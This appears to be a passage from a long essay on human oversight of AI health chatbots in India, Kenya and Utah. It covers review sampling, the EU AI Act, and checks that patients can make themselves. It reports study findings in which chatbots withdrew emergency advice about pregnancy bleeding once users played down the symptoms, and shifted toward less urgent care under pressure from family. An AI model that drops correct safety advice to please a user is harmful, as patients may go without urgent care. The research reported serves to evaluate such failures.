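With a chatbot, a supervisor has to judge the answers as well as the worker. ASHABot brings in ANMs, the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs, but only for some questions. Ramjee and colleagues describe the process:

1. The ASHA types a question, records it or taps one that the chatbot suggests.
2. Software transcribes any speech, searches the documents and gives GPT-4 the question in Hindi and English along with the passages it found.
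3. If the passages contain an answer, GPT-4 writes it up and the ASHA receives it immediately. No human checks it first.
4. If they don't, the chatbot tells the ASHA that it doesn't know and asks several ANMs whether they will take the question.
5. The ANMs reply separately. The system looks for the most common answer, and approaches more ANMs if fewer than three give a relevant reply or the vote is tied.
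6. The ASHA receives the agreed answer, and doctors decide whether to add it to the documents.

Ramjee and colleagues gave the chatbot to 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs for 107 days in the summer of 2024. They analysed the logs and interviewed 18 of the ASHAs and 10 of the ANMs. They left out those who had barely used the chatbot, so the interviews may make it sound more popular than it was.

The ASHAs sent 1,761 messages. The software classified 1,612 as clinical questions and could not answer 264 of them. It sent the ANMs 6,915 requests for help, and they agreed to about one in five. Only 19 of the 264 questions got an agreed answer, which took 59 hours on average. By then the ASHAs had usually found an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the one that arrived.

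The ANMs received no pay or other reward for this work. Some resented questions they thought an experienced ASHA should be able to answer, the reaction ASHAs had feared when they took those questions to a chatbot. Others worried about being blamed. One ANM ignored a question about how long pregnant women can safely walk because the answer depends on the pregnancy and a wrong answer might do harm. She couldn't ask for details because the system didn't allow ASHAs and ANMs to exchange messages.

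ANMs also disliked leaving a record of what they didn't know. Most preferred ignoring a question to admitting they couldn't answer it. A deployer looking at the log couldn't tell whether an ANM who hadn't replied was busy or didn't know the answer. A few ANMs did feel safer because the system combined several people's answers, which made each of them less responsible for the result.

Much of the burden came from asking so many people. The 264 questions averaged between two and three a day, which one doctor could probably have answered in a few minutes, but the system sent about 65 requests a day. The researchers wanted several opinions because ANMs' training is limited. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. If three ANMs are each right 80 percent of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help if most of the ANMs learned the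 same wrong rule about iron tablets, because they would outvote an ANM who knew the correct one.

The larger problem is that the ANMs see a question only when the chatbot reports that it has no answer. A fluent wrong answer goes straight to the ASHA, and an ANM hears about it only if the ASHA becomes suspicious. The arrangement therefore does very little to catch the chatbot's mistakes, although it does fill gaps in the chatbot's knowledge.

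Khushi Baby and the researchers monitored the exchanges during the study, and a larger programme could give supervisors the log. Ramjee and colleagues warn that a government might then use it to assess ASHAs' knowledge and decide their pay. If ASHAs knew a supervisor was reading, they would probably ask fewer basic or embarrassing questions, so the supervisor would learn less about the gaps in their knowledge.

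### CataractBot and checking every answer

CataractBot, an earlier chatbot that uses the same software framework as ASHABot, takes the opposite approach. It answers questions about cataract surgery for patients at an eye hospital in Bangalore and the relatives who accompany them, and it sends every medical or practical answer to staff to check. In the first study, *CataractBot* (2024), patients and relatives said they trusted it because of this checking.

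Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues (2024) then ran a larger study of the chatbot, following 318 users for 24 weeks. About half were patients' relatives, so many questions came through an informal intermediary. The chatbot replied in about nine seconds and marked its answer as unverified. It sent medical questions to the patient's surgeon and practical ones, such as when to arrive, to a coordinator. Whoever received the question could approve the answer or write a correction. If they did not respond within three hours, the question also went to a colleague.

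Staff approved 76 percent of the 1,797 answers and marked 18 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. In nearly half of the answers they rejected, the chatbot had said it didn't know. Most corrections added information. Based on the percentages Sachdeva and colleagues report, only about 17 corrected a fact, roughly one for every hundred answers staff received. Several of those reflected doctors' personal preferences.

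Checking took 160 minutes on average, which is much faster than ASHABot's 59 hours but may still be too slow for urgent questions. One patient asked whether coffee or tea was allowed before surgery. A patient who asks this on the morning of surgery could drink it long before a doctor corrects a wrong answer. The delay matters less for questions about recovery in the weeks after surgery.

Staff also checked selectively, leaving 1 percent of medical answers unverified but 25 percent of practical ones. Many of the unchecked questions came the day before surgery, when users repeatedly asked for details that the chatbot couldn't look up. Staff gained little by answering these, because a correction that applied to only one patient couldn't be added to the shared documents to save work later. The corrections that were added seem to have helped, since staff judged 66 percent of answers accurate and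 complete in the first four weeks and 85 percent in the last four.

These figures depend on the same people who did the checking. If a tired surgeon approved a wrong answer, the study counted it as right. Doctors disagreed, so their approval was not entirely reliable. One approved the advice that patients could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and another changed it to two weeks. Both versions ended up in the documents, and the chatbot began to give either answer or a range that covered both.

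Checking every message from India's nearly one million ASHAs would take about 2,000 full-time reviewers, or one for every 500 ASHAs. ASHAs in the Salumbar study sent an average of 0.83 messages a day, which would come to about 830,000 a day nationwide. A reviewer who spent one minute on each message and worked seven hours a day could check 420. The expense would be large but not unreasonable for a public health programme, though it might be harder to find 2,000 doctors who could be spared from patients than to pay them.

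### Staged review in Utah

Supervisors can save work by checking everything at first and less as confidence grows. Utah is testing this approach with software that deals directly with patients, without an intermediary. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot will last one year and cover only treatments applied to the skin.

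*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Only the first stage can stop a bad prescription. The second can at best lead to a phone call to the patient, and the third mainly shows whether the system is getting worse.

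An older pilot in Utah lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Accounts differ on how physicians check the renewals. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, they check renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, they check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10 percent. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs would leave some drugs almost untested.

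Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. They disagreed with about one in eleven, which seems high for a system that may soon act alone, although the software isn't always wrong when a doctor disagrees with it. The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Utah has begun an independent review.

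### How many cases to check

A sample with no errors is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If a share p of all decisions is wrong and a supervisor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a supervisor who checks 50 cases in a week has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, chance of finding no errors.

| Cases checked | No error found if 1 in 1,000 is wrong | If 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 20 is wrong |
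|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| 3,000 | 5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

Reviewing Utah's first 100 acne patients would probably expose a system that is wrong one time in 20, but could easily miss one that is wrong one time in 100. If physicians find no errors in any of the 500 cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 0.6 percent. That may be good enough for acne creams, but not for a mistake that kills one patient in 1,000, which physicians would have a 61 percent chance of missing in 500 reviews. At 50 cases a week, a reviewer would need about 60 weeks for a 95 percent chance of seeing one such mistake, which is longer than the pilot will last.

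The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If 1 percent of cases contain errors and reviewers recognise only half of them, the chance that they find no errors in a 50-case sample rises from 61 to 78 percent. The calculation also assumes a random sample. Errors may be concentrated in one group, such as pregnant patients, and a sample of 50 might include only one or two of them. Supervisors can check more of the cases they consider risky, or let software choose them, much as Penda's AI tool in Kenya reads every clinician's notes. They still need some random checks, because the software may miss the same problems as the system it is checking.

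Supervisors can also learn little about any one intermediary from a sample of the whole programme. To have a 95 percent chance of catching an ASHA who garbles one answer in ten, a supervisor has to observe 29 of that ASHA's conversations. The chatbot's log can't replace this observation, because the ASHA garbles the answer after the chatbot gives it.

### What the law expects of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act sets some of the most detailed legal duties for human oversight. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices and software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,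 training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The Act became law on 1 August 2024, and a general duty to make sure staff understand the AI they use took effect on 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as benefits decisions and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. These rules don't protect a patient in Rajasthan, though other governments may copy them.

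World Health Organization guidance has a wider reach but no legal force. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) recommends human supervision at critical points in a system's design and use. It also suggests holding everyone who developed and deployed the technology responsible, without having to establish fault, so that they cannot pass the blame to one another. The organisation's 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, the type of AI behind current chatbots, recommends that governments require independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale.

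### Could a low-paid intermediary meet the standard?

An ASHA may not meet the EU's four requirements. Her competence is doubtful, since ASHAs in the experiment by Wadhwa and colleagues said they would follow more than half of the wrong answers they saw on clear-cut questions. Her training with the chatbot lasted about 15 minutes. She has some authority because she can withhold an answer, but she can't correct the system. For support, she would need a supervisor who replies while the patient is still waiting, but the ANMs took days.

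India's kiosk operators would have even less reason to check carefully. According to Business Standard, their average monthly payout has fallen from about Rs 10,000 to about Rs 7,500 (roughly $85), and banks fine operators Rs 1,000 a month, plus a tenth of their commission, if they are inactive for more than two months. An operator who earns Rs 7,500 for 200 hours of work would give up about Rs 6 by spending ten minutes on a check, roughly what an operator keeps from a Rs 2,000 withdrawal.

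An intermediary on this pay could meet a modest standard. She could compare a dose with a printed table, refuse to pass on anything about a listed danger sign, and call a nurse, provided she was paid for the time and the nurse answered. She could not realistically be expected to notice every error a language model might make, and a law that made her responsible for catching them all would turn her into another moral crumple zone.

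The EU's rules don't require the deployer to assign oversight to the ASHA. It could instead choose a doctor who reads the log. The doctor would have the competence the ASHA lacks, but would not hear what she told the patient, and would usually read the answer too late to stop it. A deployer that takes the duty seriously therefore probably needs both.

### Does an oversight rule make a bad system look acceptable?

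Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others are meant to make human involvement meaningful, for example by requiring explanations.

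According to Green, the evidence suggests that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and gain little from explanations. Green argues that the policies still make it easier to adopt a flawed system, because its supporters can answer every objection by pointing to the human who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that human takes the blame instead of the officials who bought the system.

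In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score, calculated by a company's secret method, when sentencing offenders, partly because judges would have discretion to disregard the score. The court did not require evidence that judges could tell when a score was wrong.

Before an agency adopted an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

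People do sometimes catch a system's errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers on an American child-welfare hotline whose software had displayed some wrong risk scores because of a technical fault. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it. They had information about each case apart from the score, which may be why they did better than the ASHAs, who had only their memory of the training. This is the kind of evidence Green asks for, so it doesn't refute him, but it does count against assuming that all human oversight fails.

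*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over her own behaviour and the right intentions. An insurance employee who risks dismissal for departing from an algorithm lacks the first, and an ASHA faced with an unfamiliar question lacks the second. Regulators can use these conditions to ask for something more specific than "a human in the loop", but somebody still has to test whether the conditions hold.

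A more troubling objection is that Green's burden of proof could keep out helpful systems. If an ASHA is right 70 percent of the time alone and her chatbot is right 97 percent of the time, patients benefit from the chatbot even if she never catches a mistake. A government that waited for proof that her oversight works would leave patients with the advice they get now.

I think, however, that this objection mostly supports Green's position. If the chatbot is worth using without effective oversight, the deployer should say so and show the comparison with unaided workers, rather than justify its use by pointing to a health worker who is unlikely to notice an error. But the public review that Green proposes can also become a formality, particularly when the government running it has already announced the programme.

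### Who can see, judge and stop whom

The table describes a typical deployment in which a health worker uses a chatbot during home visits, a nurse or doctor reviews some of the answers, and the deployer keeps a log.

| Who | What they can see | What they can judge | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | What the intermediary tells her and how she behaves | The intermediary's manner, but seldom the advice | Her own use of the advice |
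| Intermediary | The user, the question and the chatbot's full answer | Errors on subjects she knows well | An answer, before it reaches the user |
| Expert in the loop | The answers or questions the system sends, but not the user | Most factual errors, if the question includes enough detail | A wrong answer, though often hours or days late |
| Deployer | The log, complaints and any test visits, but not most conversations | Average error rates, if experts check enough cases | The intermediary's access or pay, and the whole service |
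| AI developer | Its own tests and whatever data the deployer shares | The model's general ability, but not local practice | The model's availability, or a fault in a later version |
| Regulator | Documents, incident reports and inspections | Whether the deployer has followed the rules | The deployer, through fines or a ban, usually after harm has occurred |

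## Checks that users can make themselves

A user who can't judge medical advice may still be able to check parts of it. Once customers in Ghana knew the official fee for mobile money, they could notice an overcharge without understanding how the service worked. Some parts of an AI answer can similarly be checked against public information, which a deployer could give to users.

### What could work like a posted fee

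Some symptoms always mean a patient should see a doctor. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested a Kenyan diabetes-coaching chatbot on a simulated user who was 18 weeks pregnant and bleeding. The chatbot at first correctly treated this as an emergency, but when she suggested the bleeding was only from sex and had already stopped, it replied that light spotting was usually not a problem.

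A woman with a card showing that any bleeding in pregnancy means going to hospital could tell that a chatbot was wrong if it said she didn't need to go. She would only have to notice that the two disagreed, and the card could use pictures instead of words. The card would not protect her from an unnecessary referral, or from bad advice about a symptom it didn't show.

Users need a second source to check other answers. In Salumbar, an ASHA and her chatbot disagreed about whether to take iron tablets on an empty stomach. A patient could ask a pharmacist or have someone read her the leaflet in the packet. But a second source helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, and the nurse-midwife whom the ASHA consulted made the same mistake as the ASHA.

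Users can't check advice if they will never be able to see whether it helped them. Suppose that 10 in 100 people with untreated high blood pressure would have a stroke within ten years, and that tablets reduce this to 7 (both figures are invented). If all 100 take the tablets, three avoid a stroke, seven have one anyway, and 90 would not have had one even without the tablets. A patient who takes the tablets and doesn't have a stroke can't know whether she is one of the three.

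| Output | What the user can compare it with | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A vaccination date, a flat-rate benefit, a danger sign that always means referral | A card, poster or recorded message | Anything the card leaves out |
| How to take a tablet, or whether a family qualifies for a benefit | A leaflet, pharmacist or benefits office | A mistake that both sources make |
| Most diagnoses, dietary advice, treatment to prevent a distant illness | Nothing that would settle the matter | Almost any mistake |

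Benefit amounts can belong in either of the first two rows. Anyone can check a flat payment against a poster, but if the amount depends on income and household size, the client has to repeat the caseworker's calculation. Caseworkers in Los Angeles got only about half of such benefits questions right without help.

One answer can also contain all three kinds of advice. A chatbot asked about anaemia in pregnancy might list foods, explain how to take iron and name the symptoms that need a doctor. A deployer could give every pregnant woman a card with those symptoms, but she still couldn't check the list of foods.

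### Safety advice for people who can read

The Reserve Bank of India's *AEPS*, a page of advice for customers of the fingerprint payment system, advises them to ask the operator for proof of identity, check whether anyone has attached paper or transparent film to the fingerprint scanner, and insist on a slip for every transaction, even a failed one. It also advises them to tell their bank immediately if they receive a text message about a transaction they did not authorise.

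The rule about slips is a good response to operators who pretend that a withdrawal has failed, but the customer has to be able to read the slip. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) cites a national survey in which more than half of women in the poorest fifth of Indian households could not read at all. The Telugu version of the Reserve Bank's page has headings in Telugu, but the rules are in English.

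The other checks have similar problems. Customers also have to be able to read an identity card, and a registered operator who steals will have a genuine one. Checking the scanner for film requires good eyesight, though not literacy, and AePS is popular with visually impaired people. The text message reaches only customers whose bank has their current number, and it arrives after the money has gone.

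The weaknesses of these checks overlap, so combining them adds less protection than it seems to. A woman who can't read the slip can't read the text message either. If she shares a phone, a relative may see the message first, and if she asks the operator to read it to her, she is relying on the person she wanted to check.

Agents in Ghana couldn't easily tell which customers knew the official fees, but a kiosk operator often knows which of his regular customers can read. He can give accurate slips to the ones who can read and cheat the rest.

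Slips could still help people who can't read if they showed the amount as pictures of banknotes, which the customer could compare with the cash in her hand. She could also keep the slips so that a relative or a bank official could compare them with her passbook.

### Hearing the amount, hearing the answer

A spoken message can tell customers who can't read what a transaction is before it goes through. If the device announced "withdrawal, three thousand rupees" in the customer's language before she gave her fingerprint, she could refuse. An announcement that named an insurance policy would have alerted the labourer's family in Haryana. But the operator controls the device, and the State Bank of India and one of its operators disagreed about whether the bank's kiosks made such announcements. Customers would also need to know that a missing announcement is a warning sign.

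For AI advice, the equivalent would be a voice message containing the chatbot's full answer, sent to the patient as well as the health worker. This would mainly be a check on the health worker. The patient would hear a warning to go to hospital that she had left out, but not one that the chatbot had left out.

Using speech also introduces mistakes. FormBharo is a voice agent that Dalmia and colleagues are piloting with the non-profit ARMMAN to enrol mothers in a health programme by phone. They tested its components on Hindi recordings, some of them noisy or made far from the microphone. With the speech recogniser they chose, the typical language model filled in about 92 percent of the form's fields correctly. On a form with ten fields, that averages nearly one mistake per call. Accuracy may be lower on real calls, because the recorded speakers gave scripted answers and never corrected themselves.

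A caller who can't see the form could catch such a mistake if the agent read her answers back. Dalmia and colleagues gave lower scores to replies that repeated the caller's answer, presumably because repetition makes calls longer, but they say a large-scale service would need ways to confirm or correct entries. Reading back only the due date and phone number would take a few seconds and let her check the details that matter most.

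Translation also makes answers harder for users to check. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes KasaHealth, an app that answers young Ghanaians' questions about sexual health aloud in Twi, Dagbani and Ewe. Some English health terms have no equivalent in these languages, which makes it harder for a listener to tell an odd translation from bad advice. In a review of the app's translations, 18 of 29 flagged exchanges had a bad translation and one had wrong information. A review of translations will mostly find translation problems, so these counts don't show that the information was nearly always right.

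Keeping a copy of the answer can also be dangerous. A husband or parent who shares the user's phone may see a message about contraception that she wanted to hide, so the deployer should ask her before sending a copy.

### When a second opinion repeats the first

A user who doubts an answer can ask another health worker, call a hotline or try another chatbot. This helps only to the extent that the second source makes different mistakes. The other worker may use the same chatbot, and the hotline may be an AI system, like the one being tested in Nigeria.

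Getting the same answer from a model again is weak evidence that the answer is right. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small language model answer medical exam questions eight times each. It gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers (13.4 percent) were wrong. On a much harder set of questions, 79 percent of its unanimous answers were wrong. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but it could repeat them just as consistently.

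Wang and colleagues then showed the model documents containing arguments against its unanimous answers. Across their tests, it abandoned 14 to 26.5 percent of wrong answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of right ones. Challenging the model with evidence is therefore more informative than repeating the question, but it is still a poor test. If the model abandoned 20 percent of the 100 wrong answers and 4 percent of the 646 right ones, it would abandon 20 wrong answers and 26 right ones. A user who took every change of mind as proof of a mistake would be wrong more than half the time.

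Different models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For two closely related versions of Meta's Llama, the figure was 97 percent.

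A user who checks one chatbot's answer with another can miss mistakes that both make. Using chatbots from different companies does not fully solve this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers. As chatbots improve, users will get fewer wrong answers, but checking with a second chatbot may become less likely to reveal the ones that remain.

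Adding more models also helps less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, and estimated that they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives the same result:

effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With 10 judges and a correlation of 0.21, the result is about 3.5. With 100 judges it is only 4.6, and no number of judges would raise it above 4.8.

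In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but a user couldn't have known which one to believe. Disagreement between models still gives her a reason to see a professional, but agreement probably reassures her much more than it should.

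Even unrelated sources can share a mistake if they rely on the same documents. Some of ASHABot's wrong answers came from inconsistent government-approved material, which another chatbot or a well-trained nurse might also have followed. A user who checks an answer with a second person can at least ask where that person's answer comes from, and wait to hear it before mentioning the first.

### Why few complaints don't mean little harm

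To complain about bad advice, a patient must notice that something went wrong and suspect that the advice caused it. She must also know where to complain and be willing to accuse someone she may need again. An ASHA's patient, for example, will probably see the same ASHA at her child's next vaccination.

In a hypothetical case, bad advice harms 1,000 people. Of these, 200 notice the harm, 100 suspect the advice, 40 know where to complain, and 10 do, so the deployer learns of 1 percent of the cases. If it then advertises its complaint line and receives 30 complaints, it will look three times as harmful although nothing else has changed. A regulator therefore shouldn't rank services by complaints alone.

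Complaints may also be rare because the complaint line deters misconduct, as the one in Ghana seems to have done. Deployers need other evidence to tell whether few complaints mean few problems. If experts who check a random sample find serious errors in 30 of every 1,000 conversations, and users complain about one in 1,000, then users are reporting at most one in 30 of the conversations with serious errors.

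Users are also likely to complain about the wrong cases, because they notice slow replies, rude workers and advice they didn't want to hear. Mittal and colleagues point out that someone who has just played down a symptom will find a reassuring reply helpful. The woman the chatbot told not to worry about bleeding might give it a high rating, while a woman it sent to hospital unnecessarily might complain.

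A user who does complain may accuse the wrong person, as Radha did when she blamed Kiran. The complaint may also fail, as many complaints about payment fraud in India do. A complaint about AI advice would be harder to resolve than one about missing money.

A complaint line for AI users should therefore accept a simple account of what happened, without asking the user to identify the mistake. It should be free, take spoken complaints and not go through the health worker. The deployer should also call some users, because people who are asked may mention problems they didn't report at the time, as the health workers in Kano did.

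### Lay people and chatbots

Users could also skip the intermediary and ask a chatbot themselves. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works with 1,298 British adults. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, named the conditions they might have and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches.

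When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent of the time, which was worse than people using their normal methods. The gap was much smaller for choosing the right level of care. The models did this 56.3 percent of the time, and people using them did it less than 44.2 percent of the time, about the same as people without them.

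In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of these. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they had the full scenario.

The right condition appeared in users' final answers at most half as often as in the conversations. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34 percent of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7 percent were relevant, so users chose among the suggestions barely better than if they had picked at random.

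A few participants found ways to check the model. One held back some information and used it later to test the model's suggestions. Others steered the conversation away from a mistake. But two users who described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain got opposite advice, one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither could see the other's answer.

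### Newer models and better questions

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer results suggest that chatbots can get much of the missing information by asking for it. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user and were about 28 percent more accurate on average.

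When participants reported a clinician's diagnosis, the chatbot's top five suggestions included it 77.7 percent of the time. The chatbot also did better than clinicians who read the same conversations, though those clinicians couldn't examine the patients or ask their own questions. Breda and colleagues didn't assess what people did after reading the chatbot's list, so their study doesn't show whether users would choose better among the suggestions than Bean's participants did.

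Chatbots may not ask users questions unless developers design them to. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), an ordinary chatbot's first reply contained no question 90 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for one designed to ask. Users found the second chatbot more helpful, so this safer design may also be more popular, unlike the warnings that ASHAs disliked.

Stronger models still make dangerous mistakes about how urgently patients need care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended care that was not urgent enough. CARE-Bench cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, made this mistake in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model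 capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers set up the test, so the rate in ordinary use may differ.

### Users who leave the script

The participants in Bean's study could read and write English, but users of health chatbots in poorer countries often write in ways that developers don't expect. Mittal and colleagues studied three WhatsApp chatbots, which covered breathing problems in India, hearing in South Africa and diabetes in Kenya. They had a language model play the users, based on real conversations that local staff had examined.

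These simulated users sent misspelled single words and mixed languages within a sentence. Some knew their medicines only by colour and shape. Others used the Hindi expression "jee-ghabrana", which can mean nausea or just feeling unwell. Some mentioned an emergency in the middle of a chat about diet. The model MedGemma handled English well but missed short Hindi phrases, such as the one meaning "only for a week", that decided whether a person could safely join the programme.

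The Kenyan chatbot warned a woman about high blood pressure after childbirth. When she sent a polite reply, the software took her reply as the end of the conversation and closed the chat. In another case, a user said she was hearing voices telling her to harm her baby, and her message went to a menu instead of a person.

In the most serious failure, shown in the bleeding example, the chatbots recognised emergencies but withdrew their advice when users played down the symptoms. The Kenyan chatbot at first maintained its advice in only two of nine such scenarios, but did so in all nine after the developers changed its instructions and the software around it.

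These results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Bean and colleagues also repeated their study with simulated participants, which did better than the real people and were little use for predicting which scenarios real people would find hard. Mittal and colleagues deliberately made their simulated users more difficult, but they too recommend monitoring real conversations.

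A good health worker could ask what "jee-ghabrana" means in this case and look at the tablets. But another person can also make the advice worse. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). An intermediary who thinks a patient is exaggerating could have the same effect, even if they pass on the answer unchanged.

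### What direct access offers

The best argument for direct access is privacy. The Kenyan girls who hid their faces at the pharmacy might have asked a chatbot more freely. KasaHealth's developers advertise it as safe, private and free.

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared ways of asking 315 women in rural India about subjects such as periods, contraception and their freedom to leave the house. On average, women answered 46 percent of the questions when a local volunteer read them aloud from paper, 74 percent with a plain automated voice on the phone, and 89 percent with an AI voice that used local dialect and forms of address. ASHAs (community health workers) had helped to choose the AI voice and its wording.

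This fits the idea that women prefer not to discuss such things with a neighbour, but the evidence is limited. Maurya didn't assign the methods at random, only three or four volunteers handled each one, and a volunteer assisted the women in every group. Answering more questions also doesn't mean answering them truthfully or understanding advice.

Direct access can also be cheaper and reach more people. Dalmia and colleagues argue that enrolment in Indian health programmes currently depends on how many mothers health workers have time to sign up. Direct access also removes the risk that an agent will overcharge, demand an extra fingerprint or leave out part of the answer. The user still has to trust the company that runs the chatbot, which may keep a record of her questions.

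A patient can consult a chatbot as well as a health worker. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a four-week diary study of 25 patients, found that people used chatbots to make sense of medical language, prepare for appointments and negotiate decisions with their clinicians. This gives a patient some check on her health worker, though a weaker one if the worker used the same model.

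A check that users make themselves requires a phone they can use alone. A girl who borrows her mother's phone to ask about contraception avoids having to ask the pharmacist, but she may have to delete the conversation afterwards and lose her only copy of the advice.
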